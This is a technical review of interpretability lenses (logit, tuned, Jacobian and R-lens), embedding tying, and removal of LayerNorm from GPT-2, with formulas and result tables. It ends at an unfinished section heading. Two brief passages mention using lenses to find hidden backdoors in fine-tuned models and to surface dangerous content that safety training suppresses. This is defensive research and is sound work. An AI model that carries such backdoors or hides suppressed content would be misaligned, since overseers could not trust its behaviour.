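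Tying doesn't even guarantee that the lens recovers the current token. Suppose token A has the embedding (1, 0) and token B has (2, 1). A state exactly equal to A's embedding gives A a logit of 1 and B a logit of 2, so the lens returns B. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, state the general condition. With E as the embedding matrix, one row per token, and I as the identity, decoding undoes encoding only if

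W_U · E = I

Ordinary tying sets W_U to the transpose of E, and their product is then usually not the identity matrix. Gu and colleagues propose a parameterization that keeps the product equal to the identity throughout training, and argue that this gives the logit lens a more stable vocabulary. In models of 256 million to 1.3 billion parameters, it improved continued training from existing checkpoints, while training from scratch involved a trade-off between consistency and loss. The method changes only how the two matrices match, so it wouldn't by itself turn an early state into a prediction of the next token.

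### Three pairs of models

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares three tied models with similar untied ones. None of the pairs completely isolates the effect of tying.

| Tied | Untied | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B (February 2024) | OLMo-1B-0724 (July 2024) | version of the training data |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Pythia-2.8B | tokenizer and parts of the architecture |
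| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | size, and possibly the undisclosed training data |

The OLMo pair is the best-controlled comparison because the two models share their size and core architecture. The GPT-Neo model also belongs to a family whose small version has a large common offset in its embeddings, which could affect a lens independently of tying. Each comparison uses only one training run per model.

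Lopardo and colleagues first asked what the shared matrix of a tied model resembles. To compare it with a matrix from a separately trained model, they fitted a map from one matrix to the other, because separate training runs produce different coordinates. They then averaged, across tokens, the cosine similarity between each token's mapped vector and its vector in the other matrix.

| Matrices compared | OLMo, rotation | OLMo, linear map | GPT-Neo and Pythia, rotation | GPT-Neo and Pythia, linear map |
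|---|---|---|---|---|
| untied output and tied | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| untied input and tied | 0.420 | 0.525 | 0.376 | 0.507 |
| untied input and untied output | 0.440 | 0.574 | 0.456 | 0.518 |

In both pairs, the tied matrix is closer to the untied model's output matrix than to its input matrix. These numbers would be above zero even for unrelated matrices, because a map with millions of free entries can partly align random vectors. For two random matrices of OLMo-1B's size (about 50,000 tokens by 2,048 coordinates), a linear map would give roughly 0.20 and a rotation roughly 0.17, both far below the OLMo results.

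The embedding vectors of the two Qwen3 models have different dimensions, so Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's ten nearest neighbors instead. The tied matrix of Qwen3-4B shares 71.0% of its neighbors with the output matrix of Qwen3-8B and 36.6% with the input matrix. The gap is much smaller for GPT-Neo, whose tied matrix shares 40.8% with Pythia's output matrix and 37.2% with its input matrix. Pythia's two matrices share 61.1% with each other. The other differences between GPT-Neo and Pythia evidently matter more than tying does.

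A similar bias appeared in LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. Press and Wolf (2016) argued for tying embeddings in these networks in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*. They computed the similarities between pairs of words in each matrix, then correlated those similarities between matrices. The tied matrix correlated more strongly with the output matrix than with the input matrix, at 0.65 versus 0.31 in their small model and 0.77 versus 0.45 in the large one.

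### How different input and output vectors are

An untied model's input and output embedding matrices use the same residual stream coordinates, so they can be compared directly. The average cosine similarity between a token's input and output vectors is 0.012 in OLMo-1B-0724 and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) also found the two vectors largely orthogonal in several untied models. The logit lens has almost no tendency to return the input token when applied to the embeddings of such a model.

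Two matrices can place the same tokens close together even when their vectors are at right angles to each other. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) combined several measures of this similarity into an index that is 0 for two independently initialized matrices and 1 for identical ones. Six Pythia models from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters scored between 0.23 and 0.35, with no clear trend by size.

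The similarity also changes during training. In Pythia-160M, one of the measures in the index rose from 0.015 at the start to 0.494 at step 4,000, then fell to 0.210 by the last step, 143,000. A change in early-layer readings between two checkpoints of an untied model may come partly from the embedding and unembedding matrices becoming more or less similar.

### Early layers under the tuned lens

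Lopardo and colleagues used the tuned lens to measure how much its predictions in early layers still diverged from the model's final predictions after training. In all three pairs, the tied model had more divergence than the untied one, whereas it should have had less if tying reduced the mismatch between input and output.

| Pair | Tied, at the input layer | Untied, at the input layer |
|---|---|---|
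| OLMo-1B | about 9.2 bits | about 7.0 bits |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B | about 17 bits | about 7 bits |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | about 25 bits | about 12 bits |

In OLMo-1B, the gap persists across the early layers and then gradually narrows. In the other two pairs, which have 32 and 36 layers, the curves begin to converge around layer 10. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the first layers of a tied model have to work with embeddings designed for output and so contribute less effectively to the residual stream, which later layers must make up for. They also concede that the higher divergence may not reflect a meaningful disadvantage.

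Two of the tied results are too high to support that conclusion. A lens that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most log₂ of the vocabulary size, which is 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo's 50,257 tokens and about 17.2 bits for Qwen3's roughly 150,000. The measured values, 17 and 25 bits, are worse than this uniform guess. In Qwen3, which uses RMSNorm, an all-zero translator would produce the uniform guess, so the trained translator was not the best one available.

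A likely explanation is that each translator starts out as the logit lens. At the input layer of a tied model, the logit lens tends to put most of its probability on the current token, which is rarely the next token, and confident errors produce very large divergences. In an untied model, a token's input vector is nearly at right angles to its output vector, so training doesn't have to undo that error. Lopardo and colleagues trained the translators in each comparison for the same number of steps, and the tied ones probably had more error to correct.

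The OLMo result doesn't exceed the uniform limit and remains the best evidence for a real difference in the early layers. But it could have the same cause on a smaller scale. Training the translators until they stopped improving would show how much of the gap is due to the states themselves.

### Do output gradients cause the bias?

Press and Wolf's explanation for the bias starts from how training updates each matrix. Let h be the final state that the unembedding multiplies, p(k) the predicted probability of token k, and y_k equal to 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others. The gradient for the output vector of token k is

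(p(k) − y_k) · h

Every token's output vector gets such an update at every position. An input vector gets one only where its token is present, and the gradient must first pass back through the whole network. A tied matrix receives the sum of both, so most of its rows change mainly as output vectors do.

Lopardo and colleagues found that, as expected, the output vectors changed more than the input vectors in untied models. By step 20,000, the output vectors of OLMo-1B-0724 had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input vectors. They also retrained the tied OLMo-1B for 1,000 steps, recording the gradients from the input and output sides separately, and found that the output side supplied about 70% of the total gradient norm.

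Token frequency can't be the main cause of this asymmetry, even though the input vectors of rare tokens seldom get an update. Saldaña Ulloa divided Pythia-160M's vocabulary into ten groups by frequency and compared how far the two matrices had moved from their starting points. The output matrix had moved about 3.2 times as far as the input matrix overall, and the ratio was roughly 3 in every group, including the most common tokens.

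To test whether the gradient imbalance shapes the tied matrix, Lopardo and colleagues trained OLMo-1B again with the input gradients multiplied by 5. After 10,000 steps, they compared the tied matrix with the untied model's input and output matrices at the same step. With the scaling, similarity to the input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. They regard this as causal confirmation that the imbalance shapes the tied matrix.

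Both changes go in the predicted direction, but they are very small for such a strong intervention. If the input side supplies 30% of the gradient norm, multiplying the input gradient by 5 should raise its share to about 68%, other things being equal, but the matrix stayed much closer to the output side. A second test at step 1,000 is even less informative, because two random matrices would give about the same similarity after a rotation. Similarity to the input matrix was 0.172 without scaling and 0.173 with a factor of 10.

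The experiment therefore suggests that gradient size contributes to the bias but doesn't show that it accounts for most of it. The direction of the gradients may matter more. Output gradients come straight from the loss and might push a token's vector in the same direction step after step, while input gradients depend on everything the network does with the token and may partly cancel out. The scaled model also performed no better overall, and its perplexity on one test set rose slightly from 35.71 to 36.64.

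### Which models tie, and what that does to comparisons

Developers tend to tie the input and output embeddings in small models and untie them in large ones, because tying saves a smaller share of the parameters as models grow. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the two embedding matrices hold 73.4% of the parameters in Pythia-70M but only 9.2% in Pythia-2.8B. Their paper and Shravan's *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) both list which recent open models tie their embeddings.

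| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and larger |
| Llama | Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) | Llama 3 |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 | – |
| SmolLM | SmolLM2 | – |
| OLMo | the first OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B-0724, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek-V3 |

Small models will probably continue to use tied embeddings, since untying them doesn't reliably improve performance. *Leviathan* (Batley and Saha, 2026) compared a tied model of about 400 million parameters with an untied version that had about 50% more. The untied model ended with a slightly higher loss, 2.801 against 2.784, although the gap was still shrinking when training stopped. *onóna* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also found a small disadvantage for untying, of 0.009 at 142 million parameters and 0.003 at 330 million. Neither result contradicts the bias in the tied matrix, because a compromise between two roles can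 still be the better choice when parameters or training data are scarce.

Size and tying change together, so a researcher who finds that early layers are easier to decode in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-4B may attribute the difference to scale when it is caused by tying. The same problem applies to comparisons between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

These models' embeddings also differ in how crowded they are, which Guha measured as the average cosine similarity between pairs of token embeddings plus two standard deviations. The result is 0.208 for Qwen3-4B but 0.060 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.294 for Llama 3.2 3B but 0.055 for Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all the models with crowded embeddings tie them, though some don't, and Gemma 3 27B ties its embeddings but scores only 0.074. A probe or similarity measure applied to the first few layers could easily pick up this difference and make it look like a difference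 in what the models have learned about words.

Comparing tied models only with tied models, and untied only with untied, avoids most of this problem. In Qwen3, for example, 0.6B can be compared with 1.7B and 4B, and 8B with the larger models. If a measure changes little within each group but jumps between 4B and 8B, tying is a more likely cause than scale. Within a single tied pre-norm model, an analyst can also subtract the current token's embedding from an early state before applying the logit lens, because the embedding is a separate term in the residual stream. This removes the embedding's direct bias towards the input token and leaves the sum of the layers' outputs, some of which may serve to cancel the embedding.

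## The Jacobian lens on GPT-2, Qwen and Gemma 4

The logit lens and the tuned lens are not fully reliable for reading what a model has computed by a given layer, such as layer 20. The logit lens ignores drift between layers, and the tuned lens may return the final answer too early. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for drift using the model's own derivatives instead of a trained map. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed it at Anthropic to find concepts that a model is using but may never output, such as "Mars" when a prompt asks for the color of the fourth planet from the Sun (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

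### From derivatives to a readout

Suppose someone adds a tiny vector to the residual stream x_ℓ at position t. The later layers pass the change on to the final state at that position and, through attention, to the final states at later positions. The Jacobian matrix ∂x_final,t′ / ∂x_ℓ,t records how much each coordinate of the final state at position t′ changes per unit of change in each coordinate of x_ℓ. This matrix differs for every text and every pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens and over all pairs in which t′ is the same as t or later:

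J_ℓ = mean of ∂x_final,t′ / ∂x_ℓ,t

The result is one d × d matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers after ℓ:

JLens(x_ℓ) = softmax( Norm_final(J_ℓ · x_ℓ) · W_U )

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens reduces to the logit lens. At a single position, the final state is x_ℓ plus the later blocks' writes, so its derivative with respect to x_ℓ is the identity plus the derivative of those writes. The logit lens is therefore the special case in which the later writes don't change with x_ℓ.

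A model with two coordinates and two tokens shows how the logit lens and the J-lens differ. Token A has the unembedding column (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1). One later block reads the first coordinate and adds twice its value to the second. Increasing the first coordinate by 1 therefore changes the final state by (1, 2), so J_ℓ maps the state (1, 0) to (1, 2). The logit lens ranks A first for this state, while the J-lens ranks B first.

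Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens has no constant term b_ℓ. It therefore omits anything the later layers add equally for every input, so it should poorly predict the model's output.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the published code for the Jacobian lens sums over the later positions instead of averaging. If every pair of positions counts equally, this changes only the overall scale, which the final norm removes. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because they have unusual statistics and act as attention sinks, which draw a lot of attention whatever they contain. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.

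Each prompt requires one forward pass and d backward passes, one for each coordinate of the final state. A model with d = 5,120 therefore needs 128,000 backward passes for 25 prompts, though they can run in batches. After that, each reading requires a single matrix multiplication.

### What an average derivative picks out

The tuned lens and the J-lens both apply a linear map to the state, but they can give different results. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, explains why, using the name "Michael Jordan" as an example. The tuned lens uses a trained map, which learns what the final layer usually contains when an earlier layer contains "basketball", including associations that the model computes in between. The J-lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further computation, so it stays closer to what the state already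 contains.

Nanda also points out that a model looks up "basketball" at the token "Jordan" although the word is unlikely to come next. A lens that counts effects on later positions can detect this. In a 128-token prompt, the average covers 8,256 pairs of positions, and only 128 pair a position with itself. By Nanda's reading, when Gurnee and colleagues restricted the J-lens to those 128 pairs, it did only slightly better than the logit lens in their tests. If so, most of the measured advantage comes from including later positions. This weakens the usual account of the J-lens as a correction for changing coordinates, although the restricted version reportedly still gave better readings in the middle layers.

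Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the length of J_ℓ · v is a product of three factors:

‖J_ℓ · v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect on the final states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the effects agree across later positions (ρ_τ) and across texts (ρ_c). A direction with a = 4, ρ_τ = 0.5 and ρ_c = 0.25 has a length of 0.5, while one with a = 1 and perfect agreement has a length of 1. A document's topic tends to push later tokens the same way for a long time, so its direction is shortened less than that of word class, which changes with every token.

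Ostrow and colleagues tested this on four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In all four, the leading directions of J_ℓ had larger and more consistent effects than random directions. They also proved that such a direction can account for any share of the variance in the states, however small. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that small sets of J-lens directions could reconstruct at most 10% of the variance in Claude's states. A concept may be missing from the readout because the model uses it differently in different texts.

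### The original comparison

Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic does not publish the architecture of these models, so the results can't be linked to a normalization layout.

The comparison uses six sets of prompts for which the model has to compute a known concept that appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer. Each lens was scored by how often it ranked this concept near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and for passages that evoke an unnamed idea, and large for arithmetic, rhyme, misspelled words and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens did worst, and on two of the sets it almost never ranked the concept near the top. On the Mars prompt, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then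 "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but only word fragments before that, and the tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the model.

Interventions gave the same ranking. On the two-step questions, erasing the J-lens direction for the hidden concept changed the output about twice as much as erasing the logit lens or tuned lens direction. Swapping one concept's direction for another's, such as France for China, also changed the answer more often with the J-lens.

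The order reverses when the test is how well a lens matches the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens is best at every layer, and the J-lens is worst, with a higher KL divergence than the plain logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as desirable because the J-lens is meant to show intermediate steps. That is reasonable, but it means that scoring lenses by next-token prediction can't establish whether the J-lens shows those steps.

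In their comparison, the tuned lens's matrix is practically the identity in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, and nearly all of the lens's difference from the logit lens comes from the constant b_ℓ. At those layers, the tuned lens mostly returns a fixed guess that doesn't depend on the text. If the same is true of Pythia, the common words that the tuned lens shows in Pythia's first layers come largely from the lens.

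### GPT-2

An independent replication on GPT-2 small and medium found the opposite. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium, where the two were nearly tied at the remaining layer (ranks of 220 and 221). On GPT-2 small, the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands at early layers.

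A coding error is unlikely. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when J_ℓ was set to the identity, and its derivatives matched direct measurements to within about one part in a million. The derivative check needed double precision because GPT-2's final states are so large that rounding erases small changes.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, it fitted the lenses on 30 sequences, or 150 in a second attempt, compared with 1,000 in the original work. The small sample probably explains little of the result, since the second attempt gave nearly the same one, and on Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens beat both other lenses with as few as 10 prompts. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) also found that for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, fitting on 100 prompts gave nearly the same pattern across layers as fitting on 1,000.

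The second and more serious weakness is that the main score was next-token prediction, on which the J-lens also does badly in Claude. A further test used the five tokens after the next one, which is closer to what the J-lens measures, but the J-lens did worse there too. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it gave these tokens log-probabilities 8 to 9 nats lower, which means probabilities roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times lower. However, log-probability heavily penalizes confident errors, and the J-lens lacks the constant that would pull its readout towards common words. Nobody checked whether the J-lens finds hidden intermediate concepts in GPT-2, and models this small may not compute many.

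The fit itself also seems to have gone wrong. The J-lens's rank at early layers improved from 8,320 to 1,937 when the average left out the first 16 positions of each sequence, and to 408 when it left out the first 32. The J-lens was still much worse than the logit lens, but an average that depends this much on a few positions is not a good estimate of a typical effect.

The other result came from removing the final LayerNorm's bias, which favors common words in GPT-2. At the first layer, the right token's median rank rose from 43 to 910 under the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the J-lens. A random ordering of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a median of about 25,000. Noise alone would not make the median worse than that, so this J-lens must systematically favor the wrong tokens. One possible cause is GPT-2's massive activations, since a few huge coordinates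 can skew every readout in the same way.

Those coordinates also produced a misleading success. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ, most of which belonged to two of GPT-2's massive-activation coordinates, the J-lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ever ranked first across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Looking at these tokens was enough to show that a lens could score well by always guessing common tokens.

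### Architecture, scale or fitting

*JLence* is the best test of whether architecture matters. This reimplementation runs the same code on two sizes each of Qwen2.5, which uses pre-norm, and Gemma 2, which uses peri-norm.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | rank of the model's next token | logit lens better at nearly every layer |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | same top token as the model | logit lens level or better in the middle layers |
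| Qwen2.5-7B | same top token as the model | J-lens better at layer 19 (10.7% against 2.7%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | same top token as the model | J-lens better at layers 19 to 26 (11–14% against 6–8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | KL divergence from the model's prediction | logit lens better at most layers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | finding hidden concepts | J-lens better on all six sets |

Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B behave alike despite their different norm placement, so placement doesn't seem to determine which lens works better. Size looks more important, because the J-lens's lead appears between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters within the Qwen2.5 family. Qwen2.5-7B also has untied embeddings, unlike the smaller version, but this is unlikely to explain the lead, because Gemma-2-9B has tied embeddings and shows the same lead.

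*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) also supports the role of size. In its experiments, the logit lens was good enough on GPT-2 for choosing the layer at which to intervene, and its problems appeared only on LLaMA-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The J-lens may look bad on GPT-2 partly because the logit lens has few errors there for it to correct.

Scale can't explain everything, since the logit lens again does better than the J-lens on Claude's next-token predictions. The choice of test matters at least as much. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the J-lens has no lead in next-token agreement, *JLence* also tested a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The J-lens ranked "Paris" among the first few tokens by layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens did not do so until about layer 22. This is only one prompt, but the J-lens was far ahead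 on it in all four models.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) covers the most models, 19 from five families with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction in the stream that most increases its score. In 18 of the 19 models, adding a word's vector about halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words tested. In Qwen3-8B the figure was 52%, but it rose to 98.7% when the researchers added the vector at 73% of the depth. The experiment shows that J-lens directions have the expected effect across many models, but it has no logit lens baseline for comparison.

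*DANGERLENS* (2026), which looks for dangerous content that safety training keeps out of a model's answers, does use the logit lens as a baseline. The J-lens separated the models being compared more clearly than the logit lens did at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The smallest of these sizes is not much larger than GPT-2 medium, so the result also suggests that parameter count alone doesn't determine whether the J-lens helps.

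Other replications only partly succeeded. Nanda and two colleagues fitted a J-lens to Qwen3.6-27B on 25 prompts. They reproduced the results for misspelled words and for prompts in other languages, but not those for rhyme and arithmetic. On the two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the intervention may have acted on the answer rather than the concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy or the model too weak. *JLence* could not reproduce the finding that J-lens directions matter specifically for reasoning. Removing them from Gemma-2-9B lowered its score on multi-step problems by 35.6%, but removing random directions lowered it by 31.8%.

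Fitting choices affect large models too. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the J-lens improves significantly when the average includes only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest effects. Petrowitsch and colleagues used several lenses to search for hidden backdoors in fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The J-lens gave the telltale word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. This advantage mostly disappeared when they combined the layers, because the J-lens also raised the rank of the same unrelated tokens at many layers.

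No published comparison varies one factor at a time. The evidence so far suggests that the GPT-2 result is mainly due to the test and the fitting recipe, with a smaller effect from model size and little from normalization layout. Fitting J-lenses to all four sizes of GPT-2 with the original recipe, and testing them on questions that each model can answer, would separate the effect of size from the other factors.

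### Gemma 4's uneven final norm

Normalization does matter when researchers study J_ℓ itself instead of the readouts. J_ℓ predicts changes in the final residual stream before the final norm multiplies each coordinate by its gain γ. In the base Gemma 4 31B model, the gains are so uneven that the norm shrinks some coordinates about 30 times as much as others. The model can compensate with much larger values in those coordinates.

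For example, two coordinates might have gains of 0.1 and 3. One direction at an early layer changes the final state by (3, 0), and another changes it by (0, 1). Measured by length before the gains are applied, the first direction has three times the effect of the second. After the gains, the changes are (0.3, 0) and (0, 3), so the second has ten times the effect of the first.

The same thing happens in Gemma 4. An analysis of J_ℓ without the gains found a few directions that seemed to account for almost all of the influence on the output, but adding them to the running model barely changed what it wrote. The gains also affected a comparison of how similar the layers are. Including them showed an early, a middle and a short final group of layers, much as in Claude. Leaving out just the eight most extreme coordinates had nearly the same effect.

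The ordinary readout is safe from this error because its formula applies the whole final norm, gains included. The risk lies in the J-lens vectors that researchers use for steering and erasing concepts. Gurnee and colleagues define them from J_ℓ and the unembedding alone. For a model with uneven gains, the vector for token k should be

v_k = J_ℓᵀ · (γ ⊙ W_U[:, k])

where J_ℓᵀ is the transpose of J_ℓ. Software that has already folded the gains into the unembedding does this automatically.

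Even with the gains included, the strongest directions in Gemma 4's early layers still spread tiny changes over a huge number of tokens, many of which never appeared in the sample text. Measuring influence as the change in all logits gives a token the model would never choose as much weight as a likely one. This measure was therefore replaced with one based on KL divergence, which weights tokens by their probability. By that measure, the strong similarity among Gemma 4's early layers was an artifact. It is unknown whether the same is true of Claude's early layers.

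### The R-lens

A norm also affects the J-lens through its derivative. For an RMSNorm with gains of 1, Everett gives the derivative as

J_N = (√d / ‖x‖) · (I − x̂ · x̂ᵀ), with x̂ = x / ‖x‖

The first factor rescales a small change in the input, and the second removes the part of that change along x, because RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on its input's length. A pre-norm block therefore doesn't respond when the state grows longer without changing direction.

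This is a problem for a lens, which is meant to read the state's existing content. According to the derivative, strengthening that content has no effect on the next block, even if it determines everything the block writes. Averaging over texts reduces the problem because the derivative removes a different direction for each text. But states often share a large common component, which the average would still suppress. The loss can also build up over many layers, which would be consistent with the J-lens's noisy readings early in the network.

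The R-lens changes the backward pass to avoid this. The model runs forward as usual, and the averaging is the same as for the J-lens. The Hugging Face release *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* lists three changes to the gradients:

- The divisor of each RMSNorm in the residual stream's path counts as a constant. The derivative becomes √d / ‖x‖ times the identity, and nothing along x disappears.
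- The MLP's activation function, SiLU, computes z · sigmoid(z). The backward pass treats sigmoid(z) as a constant, so the function becomes a simple multiplication.
- These MLPs multiply two branches together. Doubling both would quadruple the product, and an ordinary gradient counts the product once for each branch. The R-lens gives each branch half the credit.

Attention keeps its ordinary gradients. The first change fixes the norm divisors at every layer, as direct logit attribution does for the final norm.

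The release includes a J-lens and an R-lens for each of eight models, both fitted on the same 25 prompts. Five of the models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token: four Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 27B. In tests modeled on those of Gurnee and colleagues, the R-lens outperformed the J-lens on every dense model except the smallest, ranking the hidden concept among its top ten tokens more often. The advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much bigger model with several parallel residual streams.

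The R-lens improved on the J-lens most clearly in early layers. At the word "sushi" in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens showed it at layer 14. At "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20. Probes trained on the same kinds of facts confirmed that the information is present early, usually somewhat before the R-lens shows it.

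The R-lens deliberately uses the wrong derivative, so it does not estimate the effect of a small change, and its readings need separate evidence. Its developers erased the direction for the hidden concept on 30 two-step questions. On all the dense models, accuracy fell much further when the erased direction came from the R-lens than when it came from the J-lens or logit lens, so these models appear to use what the R-lens finds.

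Gurnee and colleagues described roughly the first third of Claude's layers as a stage before concepts become available for the model to put into words. The R-lens results make that boundary less certain, because some of the apparent emptiness of early layers in Qwen and Gemma came from the J-lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) also applies the J-lens to looped transformers, which run the same layers several times.

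A later version, the J++-lens, combines the altered gradients with separate averages for eight groups of similar states, weighted by how well each group's readouts identify hidden concepts in practice questions. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that it improved their search through the weights of Qwen3.5-4B in all 12 settings. The R-lens alone had shown no advantage at that model size, so the grouping and weighting probably account for much of the improvement.

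OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 normalize only the output of each block, a layout that none of the eight released models uses. In that layout, the norm's derivative removes changes in the direction of the block's output instead of changes in the direction of the residual stream. The block still responds when the stream grows longer, which weakens the main reason for holding the norm's divisor constant.

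## Attribution and patching in GPT-2 with its layer normalization removed

Direct logit attribution treats the final norm's divisor as a constant, and the R-lens does the same for the norms inside the layers. It is hard to tell how much error this causes in an ordinary model, because the divisors are always present. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the divisors from all four sizes of GPT-2, so researchers can see which errors disappear without them.

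### The part of a norm that can't be folded

In a pre-norm model, every norm feeds directly into a matrix W. Let C be the matrix that subtracts the mean and diag(γ) the matrix that applies the gains. LayerNorm followed by W is then

LayerNorm(x) · W = (1/σ(x)) · x · (C · diag(γ) · W) + β · W

The matrix in the second pair of brackets and the vector β · W are the same for every input. Software can compute them once and store them in place of the old weights, which is called folding the norm. (A norm on a block's output, as in OLMo 3, has no matrix directly after it, so it can't be folded this way.) After folding, only the factor 1/σ(x) remains of the norm, and it depends on every write to the stream at once.

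In the earlier two-coordinate example, which uses RMSNorm, the final state was (5, 4) and the divisor was 4.53. Suppose one attention head contributed (0.1, 0) to that state, which points towards token A. Direct logit attribution attributes 0.1/4.53 ≈ 0.022 of A's logit to the head. Removing the head's contribution leaves (4.9, 4) and lowers the divisor to 4.47, which scales all the logits up slightly. A's logit therefore falls by only 0.009, and B's logit rises by 0.011 even though the head contributed nothing in B's direction.

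With r for the final state, c for the write and w for the token's folded unembedding column, the gap between the two measures is

effect of removal − attribution = (1/σ(r) − 1/σ(r − c)) · (r − c) · w

The gap grows with the score that the rest of the stream gives the token. Attributing the difference between two logits usually shrinks the gap, because the part of the score common to both tokens cancels out. In the example, attribution overstates the head's effect on A's logit by about 150%, but overstates its effect on the difference between A's and B's logits by only 12%.

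### Removing the divisors by fine-tuning

Baroni and colleagues replace σ(x) in each norm with a fixed number, the average divisor over a batch of text, so that the norm folds completely into the next matrix. Replacing all the norms at once ruins the model, so they replace one at a time while training continues on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. The loss typically jumps at each replacement, and a few training steps bring it back down. They replace the MLP norms first, from the first layer to the last, then the norms for the queries and keys, then those for the values, and finally the final norm. In GPT-2 small, the replacements run from step 20 to step 104 of a 300-step run.

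An extra loss term keeps the divisors similar across positions. An earlier version of the procedure without this term worked on GPT-2 small but not on the larger models. The precursor paper, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), used 500 million tokens for GPT-2 small. The later procedure needed about 157 million for that model and 413 million for GPT-2 XL, which has twelve times as many parameters.

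*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) uses a simpler schedule. It replaces each norm with a weighted sum of the ordinary norm (weight g) and a fixed affine map (weight 1 − g). All the norms share the same g, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0. The table gives the loss of both kinds of model on a filtered sample of the Pile, a broad text collection, alongside the loss of a control that had the same fine-tuning but kept its norms.

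| GPT-2 size | Control with norms | All norms removed one at a time | All norms removed together | All but the final norm removed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.811 | 2.876 | 2.842 | 2.837 |
| Medium | 2.572 | 2.635 | 2.619 | 2.594 |
| Large | 2.507 | 2.516 | 2.481 | 2.491 |
| XL | 2.382 | 2.399 | 2.400 | 2.384 |

Removing the LayerNorms one at a time raises perplexity by about 7% in GPT-2 small and 2% in XL. Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning doesn't close the gap to the control, and they suggest that LayerNorm has a small, lasting benefit. But the shared gate did better in three of the four sizes, so part of the gap probably comes from the removal procedure.

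These averages leave out a serious failure on the unfiltered Pile, where the norm-free GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 130, compared with about 2.4 for the original. Three of the 10,000 texts caused almost all of the increase. They contain tabs and other control characters that never occur in OpenWebText, and the loss on single tokens ran into the millions. A working final norm limits the size of the vector that reaches the unembedding for any input, but a fixed divisor does not. Kanavalau and colleagues' fully norm-free XL had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, so removing normalization doesn't have to cause this failure.

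*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) repeated the removal on a GPT-2-scale model that uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero. Replacing all 25 norms raised the loss by only 0.0087. In higher precision, folding changed no logit by more than 0.0001. The large differences seen at first came from 16-bit rounding.

### Direct logit attribution becomes exact

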